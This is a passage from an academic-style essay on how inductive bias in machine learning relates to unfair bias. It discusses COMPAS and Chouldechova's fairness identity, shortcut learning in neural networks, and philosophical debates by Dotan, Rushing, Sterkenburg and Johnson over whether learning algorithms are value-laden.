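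PULSE also makes it hard to separate the data from the learner. StyleGAN's tendency to generate white faces came largely from its training photographs, but in PULSE that tendency works like a prior, because it favours some faces over others when all of them fit the blurred picture. A skewed sample at one stage of a system can therefore become an inductive bias at the next. LeCun made a similar point in his thread, writing that anyone who builds on another person's trained model takes on its biases.

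### Unfair results without a faulty dataset

Stinson's reply to LeCun uses alphabetical order as an example. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of people who identified as white. At those rates, if children at the end of the alphabet had to wait for a teacher, as happened in Toronto, about 68 of every 1,000 Asian and Pacific Islander children would wait, compared with seven or eight of every 1,000 white children.

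Better data can't fix this, since the list of names is already complete and correct. Stinson remarks that a correction would mean forcing new surnames on people. The fault lies in using that rule to hand out something scarce. This case shows that unfair bias in computer systems doesn't always come from bad data.

A learner with the same inductive bias can also produce fair or unfair results depending on its training data. Suppose a firm received 1,000 applications from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, all from equally qualified people, and its recruiters interviewed 600 of the northerners and 300 of the southerners. A program that learns the share of applicants interviewed from each district will recommend northerners twice as often as southerners. If the recruiters had interviewed 450 people from each district, the same program would treat both districts alike.

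This program has a very weak inductive bias. It assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the district might matter, and it can match any pair of interview rates, so it accurately reproduces the recruiters' unfairness. If the designer removes the column that records the district, the program can no longer represent any rule that separates north from south. Its inductive bias is then stronger, and it recommends 45% of applicants from both districts. This is fairer, but it differs from the recruiters' actual interview rate in each district by 15 percentage points.

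In real records, a bus route or a school may reveal the district anyway. Danks and London describe a harder version of the problem. Suppose gender is morally irrelevant to a job but correlates with a morally relevant trait that is hard to measure. Using gender as a stand-in makes the predictions more accurate but seems to violate the norm against judging people by gender. Danks and London don't claim to know whether this is permissible, but they insist that no system can be unbiased by every standard in such a case, and that someone has to decide which standard matters more.

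Sometimes neither better data nor a different learner fixes the problem. In *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, Sublime (2024) argues that curating the training data of programs that supposedly detect criminality or political orientation from photographs of faces does not correct their main error, which is treating correlations as causes. Stinson's related objection to predicting criminality is that even a complete list of convicted people is a skewed sample of people who commit crimes, because police choose whom to stop and judges choose whom to believe. A learner could predict convictions perfectly and still reproduce all of those choices.

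### When a preference among rules harms a small group

So far, each kind of bias has appeared without the other. The two can also be connected, and in some cases the learner's assumptions cause the harm.

In the summer of 2020, for example, after Britain had cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed. Stinson explains that the algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the algorithm could not give one to anyone there. Grades fell on average at state schools in poor areas, while they rose at fee-paying schools. Some pupils dropped from an A* to a C and lost their university places.

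Stinson faults the model for tying individual pupils too tightly to their school's history. Stinson thinks it was reasonable to take that history into account and doesn't blame the data, which included every school's record. In the terms used earlier for spam filters, the designers had removed from the hypothesis class every rule that allows for an outstanding pupil at a school that has never had one. Such an assumption might be accurate for most pupils and still be unfair to the exception, whose grade was meant to reflect her own work.

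The objective can have a similar effect. Stinson cites work by Mehrdad Ghadiri and colleagues on k-means, a standard method for dividing data into a chosen number of clusters. It places the centre of each cluster so that the points lie close to their centres overall. Suppose 100 people live at the start of a long road, 100 at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 30, and a council wants to place two clinics. It minimises the total distance to the clinics by putting one at the start and one at kilometre 10. The five people at kilometre 30 then travel 20 kilometres each, which accounts for the entire total of 100 kilometres.

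Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective to account for how well the method serves each group. If the council minimises the average distance for whichever group is worse off, counting the 200 people near the start as one group, it can put one clinic at kilometre 5 and another at kilometre 30. The worse-off group's average falls from 20 kilometres to 5, but the total distance rises to 1,000 kilometres. The map of the road is accurate in both cases, and there are in fact only five people at the end, so there is no sampling error to correct.

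Stinson thinks researchers often assume that a model should have the highest average accuracy. Suppose that 95% of an app's users belong to a majority and 5% to a minority. One model is right for 98% of the majority and 60% of the minority, while another is right for 95% of each group. Designers who look only at the average will choose the first model, which is right for 96.1% of all users but wrong for 40% of the minority. Stinson mentions blood oxygen monitors that their makers calibrated for lighter skin, and that often failed to detect dangerously low levels in patients with dark skin.

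These examples concern the objective or an explicit restriction. In 2020 the computer scientist Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published experiments that come closer to isolating inductive bias in the strict sense. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 showed a waterbird on land.

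A network can fit all of these pictures either by learning what the birds look like or by learning to recognise the background and memorising the 240 exceptions. A standard network fitted the training pictures almost perfectly. It was right about 97% of the time on new pictures with the same mix as in training, but only about 60% of the time on the kind of picture it handled worst. It had evidently relied heavily on the background.

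Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities, where a network had to recognise blond hair. Fewer than 1% of the training faces were blond men. The network's average accuracy was about 95%, but its accuracy for the worst-served group was about 41%. They then trained the network to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst. This change alone did not help, because the network already fitted the training faces in every group, leaving no errors to reduce. When they also penalised large values of the network's adjustable numbers much more heavily, accuracy for the worst-served group rose to about 87%, and the average fell by only a point or two. The photographs stayed the same, but the heavier penalty changed which rules the network could easily learn from them.

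In another paper from the same year, Sagawa and colleagues found that enlarging a network beyond the size at which it can fit all its training examples improved average accuracy but could make accuracy worse for small groups. They proposed that such networks have an inductive bias towards rules that require memorising as few examples as possible, and supported this with a proof for a simplified linear case. If a shortcut works for the majority, a network can fit every example with the least memorisation by learning the shortcut and memorising the small minority.

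This bears on LeCun's proposal on Twitter to equalise how often each category appears during training. Alex Rubinsteyn, another participant, had objected that equalising was itself an algorithmic choice. In the experiments on large networks, the method of equalising mattered a great deal. Giving extra weight to the minority's examples failed because the network could still memorise them. Discarding examples from the majority worked much better because relying on the shortcut then saved the network less memorising.

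Sara Hooker and colleagues, also in 2020, studied the effects of deleting most of a trained network's connections so that it will run on a phone. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the additional errors fell disproportionately on kinds of example that were rare in the training data. In photographs of faces, these rare kinds often coincided with groups of people. A year later, in a passage that Stinson quotes, Hooker concluded more generally that choices of architecture, loss function and the like "express a preference for final model behavior".

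LeCun was right that a standard network has no built-in preference for "people of certain types". The network in the hair experiment would have done just as badly with blond women if they had been the rare exception. It did prefer simple patterns that cover many examples, which puts people at a disadvantage when their group is small in the data and doesn't fit the common pattern, so the errors come from the data and the learner together. Maxim Raginsky, replying to LeCun in 2020, noted that researchers already describe learning as an interaction of architecture, data, training procedure and loss function, and asked why they should drop this view when the topic is bias.

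Unfair bias does not follow from inductive bias as such, since a network that recognises the bird also has an inductive bias, as does one with the heavier penalty. The harm depends on which inductive bias a learner has, how small the group is and how well the shortcut works for everyone else. It also depends on what the program is used for. Nobody is worse off when a program mistakes a gull for a sparrow, and a mistake about hair colour matters only if a decision depends on it.

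### A theorem about fairness

The no-free-lunch theorems are about errors averaged over possible target functions. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a different result, about how errors are distributed across groups of people. It arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those not charged with a new crime, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a given score meant roughly the same for everyone. Among those with a medium or high score,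 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, according to the records.

Each side had its arithmetic right. Chouldechova's identity explains how this is possible. It uses four quantities for a group of people:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as risky who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
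- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying gives the number of false flags. To get the false-positive rate, divide this by the number of people who don't reoffend, (1 − p)N. The N cancels, which leaves

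FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs must also differ. The table shows a worked example with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| PPV | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| FNR | 200/500 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% |
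| FPR | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The court could equalize false-positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. If it flagged fewer people in group A, keeping PPV at 60% and cutting the false-positive rate to 17%, the score would miss about 74% of group A's reoffenders but only 40% of group B's. If it instead flagged more people in group B, raising the false-positive rate to 40% and keeping the false-negative rate at 40%, it would flag 280 people who don't reoffend and 180 who do. A flag would then be right only 39% of the time in group B, compared with 60% in group A. The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or the score never flags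 anyone wrongly. Neither was true in Broward County, where the recorded base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, the predictive values above, and false-negative rates of 28% and 48%, the identity gives false-positive rates of about 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's count apart from rounding.

The identity bears on moral choice because people have moral reasons to care about the quantities in it. Someone who would not have reoffended has a complaint if a false flag keeps them in jail, and a stronger one if people in another group face less than half the risk of being falsely flagged. A judge has reason to want a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant. Future victims have an interest in how many reoffenders the score misses. Weighing these interests against each other is a question of inductive risk, and because of the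 identity, a court can't avoid it by asking for a score that is equal in every respect.

A court can't use a no-free-lunch theorem to decide which risk score to expect to perform better unless somebody assigns weights to the possible target functions. Chouldechova's identity needs no such weights, because it holds for the counts of people who actually came before the court. It also separates mistakes that send someone to jail from mistakes that send them home, and one group's mistakes from another's, while an average error rate combines them.

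The identity still doesn't show that every risk score is unfair. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that unequal error rates can arise without any unfairness. In a version of his coin example with round numbers, everyone in two rooms holds a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. A predictor who can see each coin's true chance predicts heads for every 80% coin and tails for every 20% coin. One room has 50 coins of each kind, and the other has 20 coins that favour heads and 80 that favour tails. Among people whose coins land tails, the predictor wrongly predicts heads for an average of 20% in the first room but only about 6% in the second. Yet the predictor seems to have wronged no one, because each person's prediction depended on their own coin and would have been the same in the other room.

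If Hedden is right, ProPublica's comparison doesn't prove by itself that COMPAS was unfair, but COMPAS may still have been unfair. The predictor in his example uses the true chances, while a court has only records of arrests and charges, which depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop. If officers are more likely to arrest people in one group for the same conduct, that group's recorded base rate is too high. A score could then have the same predictive value for new arrests in both groups and still overstate the risk of crime in one of them.

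Chouldechova's identity applies to any method of sorting people into two classes, including a judge's hunch or a paper checklist. It doesn't depend on learning, so it can't show that learning systems in particular are partial. It also doesn't make all methods equally unfair. If a new score flagged the same people in group A as before, plus another 100 who don't reoffend, its predictive value for that group would be lower and its false-positive rate would be 60%. It would still miss just as many reoffenders. The conflict between fairness criteria gives a court no reason to use that score instead of the original.

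## Dotan's argument from the theorem to values, and its critics, 2020 to 2025

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether moral and political considerations should affect which theories scientists accept. They mostly agree that such considerations can guide the choice of questions to study, but disagree about whether they should also affect the later judgment of whether a hypothesis is true, once the results are in. In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020, in print 2021), Dotan used a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that epistemic values, the considerations that bear on getting at the truth, are never enough for that judgment. She therefore goes from something like step 1 of the five-step argument to a version of step 4, without mentioning a view from nowhere.

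Dotan wanted a theorem because earlier arguments relied on examples. In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, a 2018 conference abstract, she worried about two objections to them. If politics influenced how some biologists judged a hypothesis, a critic can say that those biologists were careless and that better ones would have kept politics out. And if the examples come from social science or environmental studies, a critic can say that more theoretical subjects are different. A theorem about all learning algorithms, which Dotan treats as procedures for choosing a theory, would avoid both objections because it doesn't depend on the psychology of scientists or on what they study.

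### From equal accuracy to values

Dotan uses Schaffer's version of the theorem, which treats every possible label for an unseen case as equally likely. In the earlier spam example, each of the eight remaining rules then has an expected accuracy of 50% on the unseen messages. Dotan infers that if we assume only that a theory about a problem must fit the past data, predictive accuracy gives us no reason to prefer one such theory to another.

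A scientist would normally turn to another epistemic virtue at this point, such as simplicity. But people value simple theories largely because they expect them to be more accurate, and Dotan has argued that every theory has the same expected accuracy. We would therefore have to justify the other virtues "without relying on accuracy" (Dotan, quoted by Sterkenburg). Dotan doubts that a purely epistemic justification is available, and calls non-epistemic values "natural candidates" to fill the gap.

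Dotan anticipated the objection that nobody really thinks all target functions are equally likely. She replied, much as Wolpert did to his own critics, that this only shifts the problem, because anyone who gives some functions more weight has to justify doing so.

Dotan also holds that her problem is distinct from Hume's. In her set-up, the same fixed rule produces the past and future labels, which is an assumption Hume questioned. The assumption doesn't help much, though, because each of the 256 spam rules is fixed, and together they give the unseen messages every possible combination of labels.

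Dotan's conclusion is also stronger than Hume's. Hume's argument leaves us without a proof that the next emerald is more likely to be green than blue. Dotan concludes that, if we assume nothing, the two predictions are equally likely to be accurate. Much of the criticism of her paper concerns this claim.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bruce Rushing argued in 2022 that nobody can coherently apply the theorem to choosing between theories. He pointed out that the theorem's equal weights come from the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally probable. Adapting an example from Bas van Fraassen, he showed that the principle gives contradictory answers when people describe the same possibilities in different ways.

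Reggie is a data scientist at a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and she knows nothing else about them. A customer asks how likely a cube is to have a side of at most 1 centimetre. There are two possible labels, "at most 1" and "more than 1", so Reggie follows the theorem and answers 1/2. Another customer asks about the area of a cube's face, in four bands: up to 1 square centimetre, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. Reggie gives each band a probability of 1/4. A third customer asks about volume in eight bands, from up to 1 cubic centimetre to between 7 and 8, and Reggie gives each band 1/8.

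But a cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre exactly when its face is at most 1 square centimetre and its volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre. Reggie has therefore given the same claim probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

The example also undermines the idea that all hypotheses are equally accurate. One rule calls every cube small, meaning a side of at most 1 centimetre, and another calls every cube large. If Reggie weights the two lengths equally, each rule is right half the time. If she weights the four areas equally, "always large" is right 75% of the time and "always small" 25%. For the eight volumes, the figures are 87.5% and 12.5%. Whether the two rules are equally accurate therefore depends on which quantity she weights equally.

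Rushing argues that Dotan faces a dilemma. If she assumes nothing about a problem, she can't choose between descriptions of it, and her probabilities contradict each other. If she chooses one description, she has assumed something about the problem and no longer has a reason to weight everything equally.

Dotan might reply that choosing a description involves values. Rushing thinks this begs the question, because someone who wants to represent the cubes accurately already has an epistemic reason to prefer some descriptions. For instance, Reggie might learn that a worker sets the cutting machine with a dial marked in centimetres of side length.

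The mathematician Henri Poincaré and later the physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by looking for weights that stay the same when the scale of measurement changes. Suppose the sides range from 0.5 to 2 centimetres, and Reggie gives the same probability to each doubling in size. There are two doublings, from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 2, so half the probability goes to sides of at most 1. The areas range from 0.25 to 4, which is four doublings, two of them below 1. The volumes range from 1/8 to 8, which is six doublings, three of them below 1. She now answers 1/2 whether she uses sides, areas or volumes. Rushing objects that some problems have no suitable symmetry, and that people may need experiments to find the right one, in which case they no longer start without assumptions.

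A theorem that Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint published in 2005 seems to offer Dotan another defence. It requires two functions to have equal weight only if, for each value, both assign it to the same number of inputs. Rushing answers that the cube problem recurs within each group of equally weighted functions. A simpler reply is that the theorem is about searching for the best option and doesn't hold for predicting labels. The earlier example of a user who regards exactly four of the eight kinds of message as spam shows this, since some filters do better than others even if all 70 such rules have equal weight.

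Rushing accepts results, such as Putnam's, that no learner is best in every possible world. He thinks anyone who wants values to decide between theories would have to argue that *our* world is one where epistemic considerations fall short, and he doubts that humanity is so unlucky. The cubes show that "I assume nothing" is a poor reason for thinking all theories equally accurate, but they don't prove that our methods are reliable.

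### The Robot Scientist

Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, likewise deny that the theorems entail that all hypotheses have the same average expected error. They add a positive argument based on the Robot Scientist, a machine that Ross King and colleagues described in 2004. It can propose hypotheses, design and carry out experiments, and interpret the results. Sikorski and Liu argue that only epistemic values are involved when such systems construct and test hypotheses, which suggests that value-free science is possible.

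The machine studied the functions of genes in yeast. Its designers gave it a logical model of part of the yeast's chemistry, and it grew strains that each lacked a gene to test which nutrients they needed. It then discarded the hypotheses that conflicted with the results and chose a new experiment. Reder, Tiukova and colleagues (2024), a group that includes King, compare this kind of work to active learning, in which a learner selects the cases to be labeled.

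Dotan's claim covers every choice between theories, so a single clear exception would refute it. Yeast is a good place to look for one, since few people have a moral or political stake in which of its genes makes which enzyme.

However, a learner that chooses its own experiments still needs assumptions. The spam filter limited to six single-feature rules can find the right one with as few as two well-chosen messages. A filter that starts with all 256 rules and weights them equally learns nothing about the unlabeled messages, whichever messages it asks about. The Robot Scientist could make progress because its designers had given it a good deal of information about yeast. Dotan can ask what justifies that background model, and Sikorski and Liu can cite decades of biochemistry in reply. The robot's results can't settle the remaining dispute, which is whether factual assumptions of this kind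 are enough.

It also doesn't matter much that a robot has no moral or political motives, because Sterkenburg takes calling an algorithm "value-laden" to be a claim about the reasons behind its designers' choices. Someone had to decide how large a difference in growth counts as a result. King and colleagues made the robot choose experiments by their price as well as by what they were likely to reveal, and reported that this cost about a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment. Saving money, a practical consideration, therefore influenced which tests the robot ran.

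Price need not have influenced which hypothesis the results supported, though. So the robot is fairly good evidence that the step from results to conclusion can rely on factual assumptions alone when mistakes have minor consequences, but weaker evidence about testing as a whole. If a company used the same program to look for dangerous side effects of a drug, the cut-off for a "result" would be a question of inductive risk, because a missed effect could injure patients.

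### Assumptions that people hold because they think them true

Sterkenburg's main objection is that it is too quick to claim that other epistemic virtues would need a justification independent of accuracy. A designer can use what they know about a problem's subject to ask which rules are likely to be accurate for it, and choose a hypothesis class on that basis. He sees no clear sense in which such local assumptions would have to "reduce to accuracy", and thinks it more natural to say that the concern for accuracy motivates them.

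This seems right. Dotan's result about equal accuracy applies to a person who assumes nothing, but she uses it against scientists' appeals to simplicity, and scientists assume a great deal. For example, an engineer who knows how springs behave will fit a straight line to measurements of a spring, rather than a wiggly curve through the same points, because she expects the line to predict better. Her reason for choosing the line is accuracy, even though the measurements alone don't show that it will predict better.

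Dotan could ask what justifies the engineer's belief about springs, which soon leads back to Hume's problem. It helps here to distinguish motivating reasons from justifying ones, as Sterkenburg does, following the philosopher Zina Ward. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing-home company votes to expand healthcare for elderly people. His motivating reason is the money he will make, while a justifying reason, which he may mention in public, is that elderly people need better care.

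The engineer chooses the straight line for an epistemic reason, whatever we conclude about Hume's problem of induction. If "value-laden" refers to motives, her choice is a counterexample to the claim that values are always involved. If it refers to justification, Dotan still has to show that values can support an inductive assumption where evidence can't.

Sterkenburg also thinks Dotan doesn't need her theorem, because her argument requires only that data don't select a theory without further assumptions. That follows from underdetermination, which other no-free-lunch results make precise without uniform weights. Relying on underdetermination instead would protect her argument from Rushing's cubes, but she would have to give up the claim that all theories are equally likely to be accurate. She would also find it hard to maintain that her problem is distinct from underdetermination, as she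 says it is.

Sterkenburg still accepts part of Dotan's conclusion. In practice, designers choose hypothesis classes partly for convenience, for example because a computer can search them in a reasonable time. He bases this on how people build learning systems, so it lacks the independence from human limits that Dotan wanted from a theorem.

### Whether values could fill the gap

If Hume's sceptical argument succeeds, no evidence can ultimately justify an inductive assumption. Sterkenburg points out that non-epistemic values couldn't justify one either, since that would solve the problem of induction. A lack of epistemic reasons also doesn't imply that values must take their place. A person might suspend judgement, or go on predicting out of habit, as Hume thought people do.

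Values can break a tie, however, and this is probably the best case for Dotan's final step. Suppose losing a good message causes the user 5 units of annoyance and reading a spam message causes 1. Under uniform weighting, each unseen message is spam with probability 1/2, so the expected annoyance is 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 for throwing it away and 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 for letting it through. Every filter has the same expected accuracy, but the user has a strong reason to prefer one that lets everything through.

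But the user has no more reason than before to *believe* that the next message is good. The user's values determined the action, and the resulting filter ignores the examples. Suppose instead that we use the weights from the earlier calculation, in which the six single-feature rules together received half of the total. After the five labels, a message with all three features is spam with probability 35/38. Letting it through has an expected loss of about 0.92, while throwing it away has an expected loss of 3/38 × 5, or about 0.39. With the same values, throwing the message away is now the better choice, because an assumption about mail changed the probability that it is spam.

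Choosing by consequences also requires predictions. The user rates the harm of a lost message at 5 because people who missed job offers in the past were worse off. If we applied uniform weighting to everything, those past cases would be no evidence about the next one, and we couldn't say which theory would do more harm if it were false. Dotan could appeal to values that don't depend on consequences, such as rejecting a hypothesis because it is insulting, but it is hard to see how that could be a reason to think the hypothesis false.

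Dotan may also overestimate the gap that values need to fill. Meta-induction gives people an epistemic reason to follow successful methods, at least among those available to them, and Schurz stresses that it isn't tied to any particular prior.

Dotan gave the theorem a wider role in her doctoral dissertation, *The Social View of Evidence*. She argues that groups decide through deliberation what counts as evidence for what, and that their norms of deliberation reflect their priorities and power structures. She says the theorem implies that no form of deliberation gives more accurate predictions than the others across all problems, and that one can do better than another only if we restrict the problems. Her examples include the former practice of testing medicines only on men, which she connects to norms that gave low priority to objections about women's health.

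That example fits badly with uniform weighting. If every possible pattern of reactions to a drug were equally likely, results from a thousand women would be no evidence about the next woman, and a trial that included women would predict women's reactions no better than a trial of men. Dotan allows the set of problems to be restricted, which can avoid this difficulty, but the restriction that matters here is factual. Women's bodies are alike in some ways that distinguish them from men's, and critics of the old trials had good evidence for that. Concern for women's health is a reason to run the missing trials, but the safe dose has to be learned from their results.

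## Johnson's argument from underdetermination and the case of digit recognition, 2020 to 2026

In 1993 the philosopher Louise Antony described a difficulty for feminist critics of science, now known as the bias paradox. The critics had argued that no inquirer is impartial, but they had also criticised particular scientists for a bias in favour of men. If everyone is unavoidably biased, the critics would have to explain what those scientists did wrong. Anyone who accepts step 1 of the five-step argument and still objects to a prejudiced hiring program would likewise have to explain what is wrong with that program's bias.

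### When a bias is a fault

Antony answered that bias is not bad in itself. She calls the ideal of bias-free inquiry "Dragnet objectivity", after an American television series whose detective wanted just the facts. As Gabbrielle Johnson points out in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), even the detective could not have worked that way, because facts alone don't determine who committed the crime. Antony's own examples include children learning their first language. The sentences they hear fit many possible grammars. On the linguist Noam Chomsky's account, they succeed because they are born with a strong bias towards grammars of the human kind, and a child without that bias would be more open-minded but would never learn to talk. Antony therefore considers it an empirical question whether a bias is good or bad, depending on whether it tends to lead people towards the truth or away from it.

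A critic can therefore condemn a prejudice without claiming to have no biases. For example, a manager who assumes that women can't do engineering will misjudge many applicants. But Antony's test is about truth, and an accurate bias can still be objectionable. Suppose teenagers steal more often than other customers in a shop, so the guard follows all of them. This catches more thieves, but the teenagers who have never stolen anything still have grounds for complaint.

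Johnson proposed in 2020 to identify a bias by its function. Suppose someone learns that a new colleague is seventy and concludes that he is bad with computers. She may believe that old people are bad with computers, or she may go straight from one idea to the other without ever having had that thought. Johnson counts both as bias, because the same kind of input leads to the same kind of output. In another article that year, Johnson extended this account to machine learning. A program that predicts someone's skills from the most similar people in its records can show the same pattern, even though no stereotype is written into its code.

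On Johnson's account, an engineer can't clear a program of bias by showing that nobody wrote a prejudice into it. A critic who shows that a program is biased still has to show that the bias is harmful, because Johnson uses "bias" neutrally. A doctor who infers a higher risk of stroke from a patient's age makes an inference with the same structure as a prejudiced one, but the doctor's inference is usually helpful.

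In a 2022 book, Thomas Kelly analysed bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A referee whose mistakes mostly help the home team is biased, because referees ought to treat both teams alike, while one who makes mistakes at random is just bad at the job. To argue from the technical sense of "bias" to the critical one, someone who accepts Kelly's analysis must name a genuine norm and show that the system departs from it. A learner that prefers straight lines does not treat all possible rules equally, but no norm of good reasoning requires it to, and a learner that did would learn nothing.

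So none of these accounts implies that a learner is objectionable merely because it needs an inductive bias. Johnson's 2024 article adds the premise missing from the five-step argument.

### Canons of inference

Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no interest in money or career could build a value-free algorithm. She sets aside the unjust social patterns found in data, the commercial pressure that real engineers give in to, and programs that run on invented data and affect nobody.

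Johnson calls whatever takes a reasoner beyond the evidence a "canon of inference". The term covers rules of thumb, Bayes's rule and the constraints in a learning program, so an inductive bias is a canon. She needs only underdetermination for her argument and, unlike Dotan, doesn't claim that all hypotheses are equally accurate.

A defender of value-free science can accept all this and reply that, once they have the results, scientists should judge hypotheses only by epistemic canons. These are virtues like the five that the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed in 1977 as marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An engineer would follow this value-free ideal by basing every design choice only on such virtues.

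Johnson adds a premise from the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can divide canons cleanly into epistemic and non-epistemic ones. In the 1990s, Longino proposed a list of virtues to rival Kuhn's. Her list includes novelty, applicability to human needs, and "ontological heterogeneity", which favours theories that allow for different kinds of thing over theories that treat one kind as standard. Johnson finds two separate arguments in Longino's comparison of the lists.

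The justification argument, as she calls it, is about how people choose between canons. A scientist who follows Kuhn's virtue of consistency prefers theories that agree with accepted ones, while one who follows Longino's virtue of novelty prefers theories that differ from them. If the accepted theories have ignored women, a feminist has a political reason to choose novelty. Longino thinks that those who choose consistency in such a case are endorsing the status quo, whether or not they notice. Someone who defends Kuhn's list by its own standards argues in a circle, much like someone who uses past inductions to justify induction. Johnson sees the same problem when an engineer picks a model with a few adjustable numbers over a flexible one because it is simpler. A colleague can ask why simplicity should matter more than flexibility.

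Her reading works well for some choices, but scientists often have epistemic reasons to value consistency. A physicist who dismisses a design for a perpetual-motion machine relies on a great deal of evidence for the conservation of energy. The colleague can keep asking for reasons. Johnson says in a footnote that showing that only non-epistemic values can end this regress would decisively refute the value-free ideal. She suggests that justification has to stop somewhere and that the decision to stop is a practical one. Sterkenburg replies that this presupposes a theory of justification on which designers must actively decide to stop. People may just run out of questions they have reason to ask.

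### The sleeping drug

In her constitutive argument, Johnson argues that the canons themselves can carry social values, so a researcher who tries to follow only epistemic virtues can adopt social values along with them. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. By her account, the clinical trials had not allowed for average differences in metabolism between men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, and many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving.

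Johnson attributes the mistake to simplicity. The researchers assumed one kind of body, and in a society that treats men as the standard case, that body was male. To see how this could happen, suppose (the numbers are invented) that a pill leaves 30 units in a man's blood the next morning and 55 in a woman's, and that driving is unsafe above 50. A trial has 80 men and 20 women. A model with one average for everybody gives

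(0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 55) = 35,

and the dose looks safe. A model with two averages gives 30 and 55, and shows that it isn't safe for women.

A defender of the value-free ideal can answer that the single average was bad science by Kuhn's own standards, because it was inaccurate. A researcher who cared only about accuracy had reason to compare the women with the men. This answer is good but incomplete, because patients also differ in height, diet, eye colour and many other ways, and no trial can compare every pair of groups. Someone has to decide which differences might matter, and a researcher who thinks of the male body as normal is less likely to check for differences between the sexes. What counts as simple also depends on the description a person starts from, as it did with the courier's units of length, and people take their descriptions partly from their society.

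The case therefore supports the claim that social assumptions can influence which hypotheses people test. It gives less support to the claim that we can't tell epistemic and non-epistemic considerations apart, because anyone could have exposed the mistake with a blood test, whatever they thought about the status of women.

Johnson also has a more general reason for the constitutive argument. Whether an induction is justified depends on what the world is like, and human values have shaped the world, so she infers that those values influence which canons will work. She thinks a preference for simplicity can stand in for the preservation of an unjust order, just as a postcode can stand in for race in a program's data.

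This can certainly happen, but it doesn't follow just from people having shaped the world. Many Europeans write a seven with a bar across it, and most Americans leave the bar out. People created this custom, but an engineer who assumes that a barred seven is still a seven is making a factual assumption about handwriting. Sterkenburg, following Zina Ward, separates the reasons for a choice from its causes and effects. He looks at designers' reasons because, if "value-laden" only means that values helped bring about a choice or that the choice affects things people care about, then practically all of science and machine learning is value-laden, and the claim is too easy to be interesting.

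### Reading zip codes in 1989

Sterkenburg's test case is a program that reads handwritten digits. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories described it in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) and an improved version in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. The handwritten digits came from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The improved network learned from 7,291 of these and 2,549 printed digits, and its designers tested it on 2,707 other digits. It misread 3.4% of the test digits, and all the digits it misread were handwritten.

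Sterkenburg separates the program's general learning rule from its assumptions about images. The rule is empirical risk minimisation, which gradient descent approximates by reducing the training error. The rule contains nothing about digits and could equally be used to fit a network to weather records.

The assumptions about images are in the network's architecture. Le Cun and colleagues shrank each digit to 16 by 16 pixels and added a border, which made 28 × 28 = 784 inputs. The first layer has 2,304 units. If each unit had a separate adjustable number for its connection to every input, plus one to set its starting level, the layer would need 2,304 × 785 adjustable numbers, or about 1.8 million. A network like that could fit the training digits in a vast number of ways, most of them useless for recognizing new digits.

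The designers instead connected each unit to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, because people can recognise shapes by combining local features such as corners and the ends of strokes. This cuts the total to 2,304 × 26, or about 60,000. They also divided the units into four groups of 576 and made every unit in a group use the same 26 numbers. Each group then detects one feature across the whole image, on the assumption that a detector useful in one place will be useful elsewhere. That leaves 4 × 26 = 104 adjustable numbers.

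The next layer averages the results in two-by-two blocks, which makes the exact position of a feature matter less. If someone writes the top of a five slightly further to the right, most of the averages change only a little. The designers wanted this tolerance because a five shifted by a pixel is still a five. The full network repeats both kinds of layer and has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent adjustable numbers.

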